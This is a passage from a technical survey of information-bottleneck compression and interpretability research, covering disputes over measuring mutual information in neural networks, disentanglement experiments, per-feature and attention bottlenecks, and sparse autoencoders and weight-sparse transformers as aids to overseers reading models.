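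According to *Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied during peer review that their critics did not know how to estimate mutual information correctly, and gave an example of a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two other estimators, one based on smoothed densities and one on distances between neighbouring points, and still found no compression phase. In 2019 Noshad and colleagues applied a new estimator to the disputed ReLU example and found both phases. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) also reports both phases for a network that classifies handwritten digits.

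The defenders were right that the choice of estimator matters. But when one reasonable estimator shows compression in a network and another does not, the finding is weak support for a general theory of learning. Lorenzen and colleagues, drawing on a review by Bernhard Geiger, list six studies that observed compression, six that did not, and nine with mixed results. Shwartz-Ziv himself wrote one of the six negative studies, on infinitely wide networks, with Alemi.

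Kolchinsky and colleagues raised a different problem, which would remain even with a perfect estimator. The original theory held that successive layers make different tradeoffs between compression and prediction. If every input has exactly one correct label and the network's output is nearly always right, the output contains almost all the information about the label, and by the data processing inequality, so does every earlier layer. The layers can differ in how much they keep about the input, but none gives up prediction for compression. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had noted that the theoretical tradeoff curve is not strictly concave when the input fully determines the label, as it does in most classification benchmarks.

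Alomrani points out that invertible networks, whose layers can be run backwards to recover the input, keep I(X;Z) constant by design and still perform very well. Good performance therefore can't require compressing Shannon information.

### What noisy and quantised networks show

Goldfeld and colleagues made I(X;Z) meaningful by adding Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden neuron, during both training and use. The noise made I(X;Z) finite and dependent on the weights. On handwritten digits, a network without noise made 50 validation errors on average. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raised this to 51, 0.2 to 86, and 0.5 to about 2,200. A little noise therefore barely increased the number of errors, and the internal representations stayed similar to those of the noiseless network.

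Their estimator treats the activations as a mixture of Gaussians, one centred on each noiseless activation, and compares the entropy of the whole mixture with the average entropy for a single input. In the worst case, the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of neurons. For one of their plots, the theory required 4 billion samples to guarantee an error below 10% of the vertical scale. They used 4 million, after checking that more did not change the result. The approach suits small layers but would be impractical for a layer of a large language model.

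In some of these networks, I(X;Z) fell during training. Goldfeld and colleagues traced the fall to clustering, in which inputs with the same label moved closer together until the noise blurred them into one group. For example, with four equally likely inputs, three of which share a label, I(X;Z) is 2 bits if the noise leaves all four distinguishable, but 0.81 bits if the three with the same label merge.

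Networks without noise cluster in the same way, and the binned estimate detects this clustering. The 2017 curves therefore recorded a real change in the geometry of the activations, but they did not show that the network had lost information. This matters for oversight because clustering may make a representation tidier, but a fact that seems lost according to a binned estimate may still be encoded as a small offset within a cluster.

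Lorenzen and colleagues removed the estimation problem in another way. They limited each activation to 256 values (8-bit quantisation) and applied the rounding during training, so the network itself used the rounded values. They could then compute the exact mutual information over all 4,096 inputs. They ran each network 50 times. The output layer compressed with both tanh and ReLU. The only hidden layer with a compression phase was the last one in the tanh network.

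Results on handwritten digits were similarly mixed. A ReLU network that narrowed to two neurons showed small compression phases, but its accuracy reached only about 90%. Wider networks exceeded 95%, and almost all their layers kept the maximum possible information throughout training. At 4-bit precision, the synthetic-data networks lost more information but also fitted the data less well, which suggests that coarse binning hides differences the network needs to fit the data.

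These exact results show that hidden layers sometimes compress their input during ordinary training, depending on the activation function and layer width, but that networks can generalise without this compression. Someone who wants a compressed representation therefore can't assume that ordinary training will produce one.

### Compression in language models

The early experiments used networks with a few dozen neurons. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in large language models. They reported that models approach the information bottleneck bound during pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They mainly studied OLMo2, an open family of models with published checkpoints from throughout training.

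Binning every neuron of such a model would take too much memory, so they used a soft-entropy estimator, which works as follows:

1. Scale each activation vector to length 1, which keeps its direction and discards its length.
2. Choose 100 random directions and compute the cosine between the vector and each of them.
3. Turn the 100 cosines into weights that add up to 1, with the most weight on the nearest directions.
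4. Average the weights over all tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute the entropy of the average.
5. Repeat the calculation separately for tokens that share a label, and subtract the average entropy within labels from the overall entropy.

For example, suppose there are four reference directions and two equally common words. Activations for the first word have their weight split equally between directions 1 and 2, and activations for the second between directions 3 and 4. Averaged over both words, the weight is spread evenly across all four directions, so the entropy is 2 bits. Within each word the entropy is 1 bit, so the activations carry an estimated 2 − 1 = 1 bit of information about the word. Conklin and colleagues divide this estimate by the maximum possible entropy, here 2 bits, which gives 0.5, and then average over layers.

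The sharpness of the weights in step 3 also has to suit the size of the model. In high dimensions, random directions are almost at right angles, so all the cosines are close to zero and the weights would be nearly uniform. The estimator therefore divides the cosines by a small number before computing the weights. For the 32-billion-parameter model, whose vectors have 5,120 dimensions, the paper's approximate formula gives a divisor of about 0.005.

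The input to a language model is all the preceding text, and most long passages occur only once. Conklin and colleagues therefore used sequences of one to four tokens as labels. They took the current token and those just before it for X, and the same number of tokens just after it for Y. Most estimates used 10,000 samples of web text.

The models with 7 and 32 billion parameters first gained information about both X and Y, then moved towards the bound at about the time the prediction loss began to level off. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase, then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the bound. Conklin and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity to compress so much data. They also found that size isn't the only factor. In Pythia, another open family, the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding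 late in its much shorter training.

The ratio I(Z;Y)/I(X;Z) summarises each model and equals 1 at the bound. Across 47 open models, the token-level ratio had a correlation of 0.52 with average score on six benchmarks, while I(Z;Y) alone had a correlation of only 0.08. The ratio did not predict how well models follow precise instructions (0.07). The amount of information a model keeps about which of two answers people prefer was a better predictor of the average score, with a correlation of 0.76. This suggests that which information a model keeps matters at least as much as how much it compresses its input.

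The broad pattern appears robust. It was still there when Conklin and colleagues used 50 reference directions instead of 100, and when they used two other datasets. They are careful to say that they don't estimate the true entropy of a model's representations and that the figures are for comparing models on the same data. There are several reasons to take this warning seriously:

- With 100 reference directions, a layer can register at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. Distinguishing 50,000 equally likely tokens takes 15.6 bits, so the estimator describes only the coarse arrangement of the activations. It also ignores anything that the model stores in their length.
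- The bound is the line I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y), which follows from the data processing inequality. The true limit may be lower, and computing it for natural language is intractable.
- Rare labels push the ratio towards 1. If every sequence in the sample occurred only once, the preceding and following sequences would each single out one activation, and the two estimates would be equal whatever the model had learned. Estimates for one to three tokens begin to settle by 5,000 samples, but those for four tokens are noisy enough that some models appear to cross the bound.

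The token-level results are the most reliable. With longer sequences, information about Y fell along with information about X, so the models were also discarding relevant information. The study is good evidence that large models reorganise their activations in a consistent way during pre-training, but it can't show an overseer that a particular fact is gone from the model.

### Two newer measures

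In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) responded to the dispute by redefining complexity. Their theory is based on synergy, the information that several inputs provide together but not separately. For example, neither a nor s alone gives any information about the earlier bit t, which is 1 when a and s differ, but together they determine it.

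The complexity term averages how much information each input feature, and the set of all other features, carries about the network's output, after a reweighting that emphasises correct predictions. Suppose the inputs are a and s and the network is always right. The complexity is 0.5 bits if the output is a copy of a, and zero if the output is t. Both outputs carry exactly 1 bit about the input, so the ordinary measure would be the same for both.

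With this measure, Westphal and colleagues found compression phases for five activation functions, including ReLU, whereas the standard measure showed compression only for tanh. They also found compression phases in image classifiers with up to 110 layers. But a fall in the new quantity means the output relies less on individual features and more on combinations, so these results don't confirm the 2017 claim about hidden layers. The measure also compares inputs with outputs and gives one curve for the whole network, so it can't show what a particular layer keeps. The main experiments still used binning, although Westphal and colleagues repeated them with another estimator.

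In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (October 2026) measured how well a decoder can reconstruct a layer's input from its output. They studied nine image classifiers made of convolutional layers, which apply the same filters to one small patch of the image or feature map at a time. For each layer, they fitted a linear decoder to 40,000 patches and tested it on 8,000 others. The score is R², the share of the variation in the patches that the decoder reproduces.

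In seven of the nine networks, the score fell steeply with depth. Among layers with filters larger than a single position, the first scored close to 1.0 and the last 0.1 to 0.4. To test how much each layer's learned weights contribute to this decline, Spiridonov and colleagues replaced them with random ones and gave the layer the same patches. Across 13 trained models, the average difference in score between trained and random weights ranged from −0.103 to +0.039. In ResNet50, a widely used network, it was −0.003. Most of the decline therefore comes from the shape of the layers and the patches that reach them, and little from the learned weights.

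The best predictor of the score was the number of independent directions of variation in the patches relative to the number of output channels. A layer's size alone is a poor guide to how much it loses. Four layers of ResNet50 have identical dimensions but scored 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. The highest-scoring layer's patches had about half as many directions of variation as the other layers' patches.

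Recoverability is easy to interpret, but it is measured against each layer's own input, so the scores don't show how much of the original image survives to a given depth. It also gives more weight to large variations, so a single bit that matters for safety but accounts for little of the variance may hardly affect the score. Stronger decoders recovered more from narrow layers, and the study failed both decoder-quality checks that Spiridonov and colleagues had set in advance. The difference between trained and random weights was more stable, with the same sign for the weakest and strongest decoders in 18 of 20 cases.

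### A procedure for measuring compression

The right measure depends on the network and on what the result is for:

| Situation | What to measure | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| The layer has built-in noise, as in a VIB | the rate, with a prior fitted to the codes | an upper bound on I(X;Z) |
| The layer uses few discrete values | the exact information over a fixed dataset | exact for that dataset, and at most log₂ of the number of inputs |
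| The layer is small and the network works well with added noise | the estimator of Goldfeld and colleagues | an estimate for the noisy network only |
| The model is large and deterministic | soft entropy | a comparison between models or checkpoints |
| A particular fact should have disappeared | how well a decoder or probe can recover it | a lower bound on what remains |

The last row is often the most useful for oversight. If a classifier predicts a property A from Z with an average loss of L bits on new data, then Z carries at least about H(A) − L bits about A. For example, if A is a fair bit s and the loss is 0.47 bits, Z carries at least about 0.53 bits about s. For a noisy layer, the rate gives an upper limit on the information Z carries, and a decoder gives a lower limit. None of these measures shows whether a person could interpret that information, which needs separate tests.

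The most important control for a compression objective is the same architecture trained without the penalty, on the same data and with several random seeds. An untrained network shows how much of the effect comes from the architecture. Shuffling the labels and measuring again shows how much information the estimator reports when there is none. A small artificial case with a known answer, such as the three-bit input, is also a useful test of the estimator.

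The next step is to vary the estimator's settings. For binning, this means trying at least 30, 100 and 256 bins; for soft entropy, changing the number of reference directions; and for added noise, halving and doubling the noise. If the conclusion changes, the measurement does not support it. In networks without skip connections, the data processing inequality provides another check. Lorenzen and colleagues' 30-bin estimates for the ReLU network violated this inequality, so those estimates were wrong.

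A report should name the quantity measured, for example "binned information with 30 bins per neuron" instead of I(X;Z). It should give the layer, the dataset and number of inputs, the noise or bin size, the units, the highest value the method can return, and the spread across seeds. It should also give I(Z;Y) or task accuracy at the same checkpoint, since a network that has learned nothing can look perfectly compressed. Where the method allows, it should include the highest per-input values as well as the average.

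## Testing whether compressed representations are easier to read

The information bottleneck penalises the number of bits a network keeps about its input, regardless of how they are arranged. A network can therefore keep very few bits and still store them in a form that nobody can read. Whether compression helps a reader depends largely on the rest of the training setup, such as the noise, the decoder and the position of the bottleneck.

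### Equal scores for readable and scrambled codes

Suppose an invertible map f re-encodes a representation Z as f(Z). By the data processing inequality, f(Z) carries no more information about the input than Z does. The inverse map recovers Z from f(Z), so Z carries no more than f(Z) either. Therefore

I(X; f(Z)) = I(X; Z)

The same argument applies to the target Y, so re-encoding changes neither term of the bottleneck objective, whatever the value of β.

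The codes (a, s) and (a, t) from the three-bit example, where t = a XOR s (1 when the two differ), therefore get equal scores. But a linear probe cannot recover s from (a, t). Such a probe outputs 1 when w₁a + w₂t is above some threshold c. To recover s, it must output 0 when a and t are both 0, so c is at least 0. It must also output 1 when exactly one of them is 1, so w₁ and w₂ are each above c. Then w₁ + w₂ is also above c, so the probe outputs 1 when a and t are both 1, although s is 0 in that case. The code (a, t) is also awkward to edit, because changing a while holding t fixed changes s.

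Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, make the same objection for classifiers. They want a representation to be informative about the class, compressed, usable with a simple decision rule, and robust to small disturbances, and they show that the information bottleneck objective captures only the first two properties. In one of their examples, two networks get the same score, but a threshold at 0.5 is enough to separate the classes in one network's output, while the other's output needs a more complicated rule. In another, two networks get the same score, but only one still classifies a slightly noisy input correctly.

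Some re-encodings do less damage than XOR. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, imagine a code for faces with one number each for head direction, skin brightness and hair length. After a rotation, the first number becomes 0.75 of head direction plus 0.25 of skin brightness plus 0.61 of hair length, and no number has a meaning of its own. A person reading one number at a time can no longer identify the factors, but a linear probe can still recover each one exactly. Katende (2025), in *Interpretive Efficiency*, proposes a score for how much task-relevant information an interpretable representation passes on, and requires by axiom that invertible linear re-encodings leave it unchanged. The rotated face code would therefore score as well as the original, even though it is harder for a person to read.

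### What invariance and noise contribute

Achille and Soatto argue for compression because it makes a representation invariant to nuisances, which are irrelevant changes in the input. Their upper bound on nuisance information, I(X;Z) − I(X;Y), is nearly tight, since some nuisance always comes within H(Y|X) of it, and H(Y|X) is zero when the input determines the target. A sufficient representation is therefore as insensitive to nuisances as it can be exactly when it is minimal. In the example, (a, s) and (a, t) both drop the noise bit n, so both codes give a reader the same benefit of one less source of irrelevant variation to deal with.

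Achille and Soatto suggest choosing among equivalent codes by minimising total correlation, which measures dependence between components. They prove that limiting the information in the weights of a single layer with noisy weights reduces the sum of I(X;Z) and total correlation. The proof assumes uncorrelated inputs, and their result for several layers covers only I(X;Z). Independence is also an imperfect proxy for readability. The bits a and t are independent, but Amjad and Geiger point out that features people understand, such as an object's size and weight, often are not.

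The VIB penalises dependence through its prior. A standard normal prior treats the dimensions as independent, which splits the rate into three parts:

rate = I(X;Z) + total correlation of Z + Σ KL(p(zᵢ) ‖ r(zᵢ))

The last part measures how far each dimension's distribution is from its prior. *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (2017) likewise notes that, with a factorised prior, the objective bounds total correlation. But a standard normal prior is unchanged by rotation, so it does not favour one set of axes over another.

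The encoder's noise makes training favour some axes over others. Rolínek and colleagues studied variational autoencoders (VAEs), which combine the VIB's rate penalty with a reconstruction loss. The encoder usually adds independent noise to each dimension. Suppose that moving one dimension by one unit changes the output by 10 units, and moving the other changes it by 1. Noise with variances v₁ and v₂ then adds 100v₁ + v₂ to the squared error. When the noise is small, its contribution to the rate depends only on the product v₁v₂. If that product is 0.0001, the smallest added error is 0.2, at v₁ = 0.001 and v₂ = 0.1. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, moving either dimension by one unit changes the output by about 7.1 units, and the smallest added error at the same rate is 1.01. Training therefore favours the unrotated code, whose axes resemble those of principal component analysis (PCA),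 which finds the directions in which data vary most. *Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) reports the same preference in a simple linear model.

Rolínek and colleagues call the effect accidental because they assume that people adopted independent noise for computational convenience. The effect would disappear if both dimensions changed the output by 10 units, because rotation would then make no difference. The analysis concerns reconstruction, so it does not automatically apply to a VIB trained on labels. The effect also cannot solve the XOR problem, because (a, s) and (a, t) both put the four cases at the corners of a square, and equal noise on each coordinate blurs both squares equally. The objective can favour (a, s) only if it specifies a limited reader, as the decodable bottleneck of Dubois and colleagues does.

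### The disentanglement experiments

Much of the early evidence comes from research on disentanglement, which here means giving each factor behind the data its own dimension. This is stricter than Achille and Soatto's definition, which requires only independence. The best-known method was the β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with an adjustable weight β on the rate. In a β-VAE trained on photographs of faces, one dimension controlled the direction of the head and little else. Methods based on VAEs dominated the disentanglement benchmarks by 2018, according to Rolínek and colleagues.

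In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no method can guarantee disentanglement from unlabelled data alone. Suppose two independent standard normal factors generate the images. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new variables that are also independent and standard normal, but each mixes both original factors. A model built on either pair can generate the same images, so it is impossible to tell from the images which pair is the real one. The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density. Disentangling the factors therefore requires assumptions about both the model and the data.

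They also trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods, six penalty strengths, seven image datasets with known factors and 50 random seeds. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Models with a poorly chosen penalty strength but a lucky seed often scored higher than models with a well-chosen penalty strength and an unlucky seed.

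Choosing a good model without labels was also hard. Locatello and colleagues picked the settings that had scored best with one seed. A model with those settings did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time on the same dataset and metric, but only 54.9% of the time on a different dataset and metric, which is barely better than chance.

Stronger penalties also generally made the dimensions of the noisy code less dependent on each other, but made those of the mean code, which people usually read, more dependent. Classifiers did not reliably learn the factors from fewer examples when the representations were more disentangled. Locatello and colleagues caution that their models were not reliably disentangled and that they did not test interpretability. The extended study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reached the same conclusions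 with over 14,000 models and eight datasets.

Later work traced the early successes to benchmarks that happened to suit the PCA-like preference described above. In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) made small changes to the standard images that kept every factor intact but altered how much each one contributed to the variance. The leading VAE methods then failed to disentangle the factors, while a method not based on VAEs did as well as before.

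Newer methods do better by adding assumptions about layout. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues, 2023) restricted codes to a grid of discrete values, which greatly improved disentanglement without making reconstruction worse. *Tripod* (Hsu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) combined a grid with independent dimensions and a limit on how much one dimension can alter another's effect on the output. The best results required all three, and simply combining existing versions of the techniques brought little benefit. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (Baykal, Kandemir and Unal, 2024) also beat earlier methods on two metrics by combining discrete values with a total correlation penalty. These results are consistent with the theorem, and they suggest that a designer who wants a readable layout has to build a preference for it into the model,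 because raising β does not work as well.

### One bottleneck for each input feature

A designer can avoid much of the layout problem by putting a separate bottleneck on each input that already has a name. Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *Interpretability with full complexity by constraining feature information*, do this for tables of data with the distributed information bottleneck. They argue that a single bottleneck on the whole input lacks interpretability because the code can be any black-box function of the input. In their method, each feature Xᵢ has its own noisy encoder and code Uᵢ, and a network of any complexity combines the codes to make a prediction. Training minimises

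prediction loss + β · Σ KL(p(uᵢ|xᵢ) ‖ r(uᵢ))

If the features are a, s and n, the code for s cannot contain a XOR s, because its encoder never receives a. The rate of each code gives an upper bound on how much the model uses that feature. A single training run covers the whole range of compression by starting with almost no penalty and raising β until no information remains.

One dataset gives the number of bicycles rented, along with 12 descriptors of the date, time and weather. With 2 bits of information in total, the model mostly distinguished commuting hours, the middle of the night and the rest of the day, and it used a little information about temperature. With 4 bits, it also distinguished working days from other days and the evening commute from the morning one, and it predicted about as well as an additive model, which sums a separate effect for each feature. With 8 to 16 bits, it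 used nearly all the information about the hour and distinguished winter from the warmer seasons.

The method lost little accuracy on this dataset. Its typical error was 38.0 rentals, compared with 36.2 for the best black-box model and 99.9 for an additive neural network. When predicting deaths in intensive care, it did slightly better than all its rivals on one dataset and worse than most of them on another. That task and another on protein levels in mice both needed information from many features at once, so a reader has much more to follow.

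*Information decomposition in complex systems via machine learning* (Murphy and Bassett, 2023) tested the same method on a circuit of AND, OR and XOR gates with ten binary inputs, small enough to calculate the information in all 1,024 subsets. The method correctly handled features that matter only in combination, and one training run found most of the best subsets. In a simulated glass under strain, the model used 100 density measurements to predict whether a region was about to rearrange. It was 71.8% accurate with a single bit of information from those measurements and 91.3% accurate with 20 bits. The single bit combined fractions of a bit from several measurements, so one bit need not correspond to one yes-or-no question.

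Murphy and Bassett warn that readers can easily over-interpret these codes. The codes show which values of a feature the model can distinguish, but not how it uses those distinctions, because the network that combines the codes is still a black box. The method also needs input features that are individually meaningful, unlike single pixels.

### Bottlenecks on attention

*From independent patches to coordinated attention* (Murphy, 2026) applies this idea inside a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and keeps a running representation of each one, called its residual stream. Attention heads move information between patches, and other layers process each patch separately. Murphy put a bottleneck on every head's output before the network adds that output to the residual stream. Each bottleneck encodes the output as a noisy Gaussian code and then decodes it. The training loss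 is the usual classification loss plus β times the total rate.

The experiments used a small model with 12 blocks of three heads each, giving 36 bottlenecks. Murphy trained each model from scratch for 1,000 epochs on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, keeping β fixed throughout. The final prediction averages over all patches, so a model whose heads transmit nothing can still classify images by combining separate predictions from each patch. These β values can't be compared with those in earlier sections.

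Murphy counted a head as active if its rate exceeded 0.01 nats for at least one patch in the validation images:

| β | Active heads | What Murphy found in them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | signals whether a patch resembles others in the image |
| 4 | 4 | one head responds to repetition, and another that Murphy tested does not |
| 1 | 14 | one head partly matches the repetition head, with few other close matches |
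| 0.01 | 36 | no account of individual heads |

At β = 10, the single active head used one dimension, so its message was a single positive or negative number. Murphy looked at the patches with the strongest messages and guessed that the head was marking repeated patterns. To test this, Murphy took 1,024 images, chose a random patch in each, and pasted copies of it elsewhere in the image. As the number of copies increased from 4 to 16 to 64, the head's message moved further in the same direction. In all three training runs at β = 10, one active head appeared to respond to repetition, and these heads carried largely the same information.

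The loss in accuracy depends on how much a reader wants to understand. The unmodified transformer was right 78.2% of the time, and a version without attention 69.2%. Transmitting about one nat for every ten patches raised accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points over the version without attention, and about one nat per patch added roughly 2 more. With β = 0, accuracy came within about a point of the unmodified model, so the bottleneck modules themselves may slightly reduce accuracy. The models whose individual heads Murphy could explain were the most restricted, and Murphy acknowledges a wide gap between them and models that approach full accuracy.

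This is the most direct evidence that compression can make part of a transformer easier to read, but it covers only communication between patches. The processing within each patch has no bottleneck, and since the model reaches 69.2% accuracy without attention, most of the accuracy comes from computation that is no easier to read. The copying test also doesn't show how the head's message affects the classification, only what changes the message.

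### Tests to run on a compressed model

Every test of readability needs an uncompressed control with the same accuracy, since a less accurate model may be easier to read only because it does less. If compression lowers accuracy, the control should be a smaller network or one with less training. As when measuring compression, training the same architecture, including the bottleneck modules, with β = 0 is also useful, as is using several random seeds for each version.

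The codes (a, s) and (a, t) show what the tests can detect, since the bottleneck objective scores them equally:

| Test | Code (a, s) | Code (a, t) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for s | 1 usable bit | 0 usable bits |
| Larger probe for s | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Second coordinate compared with that of another run storing (a, s) | identical | unrelated |
| Guessing s from the second coordinate alone | 100% correct | 50% correct |
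| Flipping the first coordinate | changes a only | changes a and s |

To compare probe accuracy, evaluators should choose the type of probe and the properties to look for before training, including some properties that are not part of the target. They should then train the same type of probe on the compressed model and the control, with the same number of labelled examples, and compare the probes' losses on new inputs. A linear probe on 4,000 activations has many more weights than one on a ten-dimensional code, so the comparison is fairer if the control has an equally narrow layer. Comparing accuracy after 100 and 10,000 examples, as Locatello and colleagues did, is also useful because an overseer often has few labelled cases. The probe should read the same values that the rest of the network uses, whether those are noisy codes or their means.

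One test is whether separate training runs organise their representations in the same way. If they don't, an overseer has to interpret every new model from scratch. Murphy compared heads by treating each one's messages as a soft grouping of the patches and calculating how much information two groupings share, on a scale from 0 to 1. Re-encoding doesn't change this score, so it should be calculated for individual heads or dimensions. With whole codes, (a, s) and (a, t) would match perfectly.

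**Predicting behaviour.** In this test, people, or a language model acting as the reader, see the representation for some inputs and the model's answers, then use the representation to predict the model's answers on new inputs. A second group should do the same with the control, and a third should see only the inputs, because people can often guess a model's answer without knowing anything about its internals. Difficult cases are the most informative. Murphy found that models across the whole range of compression agreed on most images, so drew many of the examples for closer study from the 10% on which the versions with and without attention differed most. Murphy did not test whether people could predict the models' answers, which would come closest to measuring what an overseer needs.

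When a coordinate appears to represent a property, a targeted intervention can test whether it does. The experimenter changes the property in the input and checks that the coordinate moves, as Murphy did with copied patches, then changes the coordinate directly and checks that the output changes as predicted. The experimenter also records the side effects on other properties and compares them with those of a random change of the same size. In the control, the experimenter makes the corresponding change along the best direction a linear probe can find, because a network that stores features in superposition may have no single coordinate to edit.

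## Using sparsity to get readable features and circuits

A layer with fewer neurons can be harder to read than a wide one, because a network can store more features than it has neurons. Sparsity methods therefore give a network, or a description of its activations, many units but let it use only a few at a time.

### Why fewer neurons can be harder to read

In the simplest case of superposition, two features share one neuron. The network stores one feature as positive values and the other as negative values, so +0.8 means the first is present and −0.8 means the second is. If both are present at equal strength, they cancel out and the network loses both. This works well only if the two rarely occur together, which is likely when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs.

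In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained small networks with 20 neurons to store different numbers of features. With 20 features, each had its own direction regardless of sparsity. With 40 features, each absent from 80% of inputs, none had its own direction. With 160 features, each absent from 99% of inputs, every feature overlapped slightly with many others.

*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) calculates how much a network can gain by overlapping features. The network compresses a large number of features into d neurons and then reconstructs them. Each feature is present with probability p. If no features overlap, the best possible reduction in reconstruction error is proportional to p · d. With a cubic activation function and very rare features, overlapping them raises this to p · d³.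 For 10 neurons, that is a hundredfold improvement, up to a constant factor. A training objective that narrows a layer but still rewards accuracy may therefore encourage the overlap that makes single neurons unreadable.

### Counting features with entropy

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, proposed a way to measure this packing. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations, add up how strongly each entry in its dictionary fires over many inputs, and divide by the total for all entries, which gives entry i a share pᵢ. The effective number of features is

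F = e^H(p), where H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Four entries with equal shares give F = 4. If one entry has 70% of the total and three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition, which for a layer with two neurons is 2 in the first case and about 1.3 in the second. Bereska and colleagues call any value above 1 lossy compression, because the features must then interfere with one another.

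In 100 toy networks that represented 20 features with 5 neurons, this measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed directly from the networks' weights. It also showed that narrowing a layer doesn't always cause superposition. When Bereska and colleagues compressed small transformers that sort or reverse sequences, the score rose to about 1 and then performance collapsed. They think this is because such tasks use the same features on most inputs, so the features aren't sparse enough to share neurons.

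Their most surprising result concerns adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs with small changes chosen to fool it. Elhage and colleagues had suggested in 2022 that attackers exploit the interference between overlapping features. If so, adversarial training should always reduce the feature count. In fact the effect depended on how hard the task was and how much capacity the network had:

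- On two-class tasks, the count rose to as much as double. On ten-class tasks, it fell by up to 60%.
- Networks with 8 hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes.
- In ResNet-18, an image classifier, early layers lost up to half their features and late layers gained up to four times as many.

Bereska and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads networks with spare capacity to add defensive features and networks without it to drop features. Other researchers have found that adversarially trained networks are often easier to interpret. Having fewer features is therefore unlikely to fully explain why they are easier to interpret, although Bereska and colleagues did not measure interpretability.

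The feature count F depends on the autoencoder. With a weak sparsity penalty, F kept growing as the dictionary grew, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using it to compare networks under identical settings. F also doesn't measure I(X;Z), the mutual information between the input and the representation. If only two dictionary entries ever fire, always at the same constant strength, F is 2 but the entries carry no information about the input.

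### Explanations as codes

Ayonrinde and Pearce apply information theory to the autoencoder's output, which they treat as a message. The sender names the dictionary entries that fire and gives their strengths, and the receiver uses the same dictionary to rebuild the activations to within an agreed error. If L₀ entries fire out of D, and each strength takes B bits, the message costs at most about

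L₀ · (B + log₂ D) bits

Naming one entry in a dictionary of 16,384 takes 14 bits, so naming 20 active entries takes at most 280 bits. Coding their strengths at 7 bits each brings the total to 420. The receiver doesn't need to know the order of the entries, and a code that ignores order can name all 20 in about 219 bits instead of 280. The sender must also transmit the dictionary, but only once, so this matters less as the number of messages grows. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) accounts for the dictionary during training by penalizing each entry that the code uses at all.

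Ayonrinde and Pearce compared three ways to describe the activations of GPT-2, an early language model. A published autoencoder with 65 active entries out of 25,000 needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 activations directly needs 5,376 bits. The sparsest option would be a dictionary with one entry for every possible 128-token input. Only one entry would fire for each input, but identifying it would take 1,999 bits, or 2,006 with its strength. (The paper gives 13,993 bits, apparently because it multiplies by 7 where its formula adds 7.) The comparison slightly favors the autoencoder, because it reproduces only 93% of the variance while the other two codes are exact.

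A penalty on L₀ alone ignores the bits needed to specify which entries are active, so it pushes towards that enormous dictionary. In the three-bit example, a and s are independent fair coins, so a dictionary with one entry for each has one active entry on average. A dictionary with three entries, for "a only", "s only" and "both", has 0.75. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so a sparsity penalty favours the one with three entries. Coding separately whether each entry is on or off takes 2 bits with two entries and 2.43 bits with three, so minimizing description length favours two. An overseer would also prefer two, because with three entries no single entry represents s.

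This is called feature splitting, and it can continue until every input has its own entry. Minimizing description length doesn't completely prevent it, because if a and s nearly always occurred together, an entry for "both" would shorten the message. That entry might also be a sensible concept.

Description length can also favour dictionaries with more structure. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) groups entries into blocks that fire together. If 16,384 entries form 4,096 blocks of four, naming five blocks takes at most 60 bits, compared with 280 for 20 separate entries. Block codes described the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, in fewer bits than an ordinary sparse autoencoder at every dictionary width and sparsity level tested. The reader then has to interpret four-dimensional blocks, which may or may not be easier than interpreting single entries.

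### Transformers with few connections

A model's computation can be hard to read even when its features are readable. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread explains that features are connected through a space with too few dimensions, so the connections are in superposition as well. Two features that never interact in practice can therefore have a large weight between them. Leo Gao of OpenAI argues in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that forcing most weights to zero is a straightforward way to eliminate these misleading connections.

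In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, from all the weights to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about one in four activations to be nonzero. Because most weights are zero, each neuron can read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many of them.

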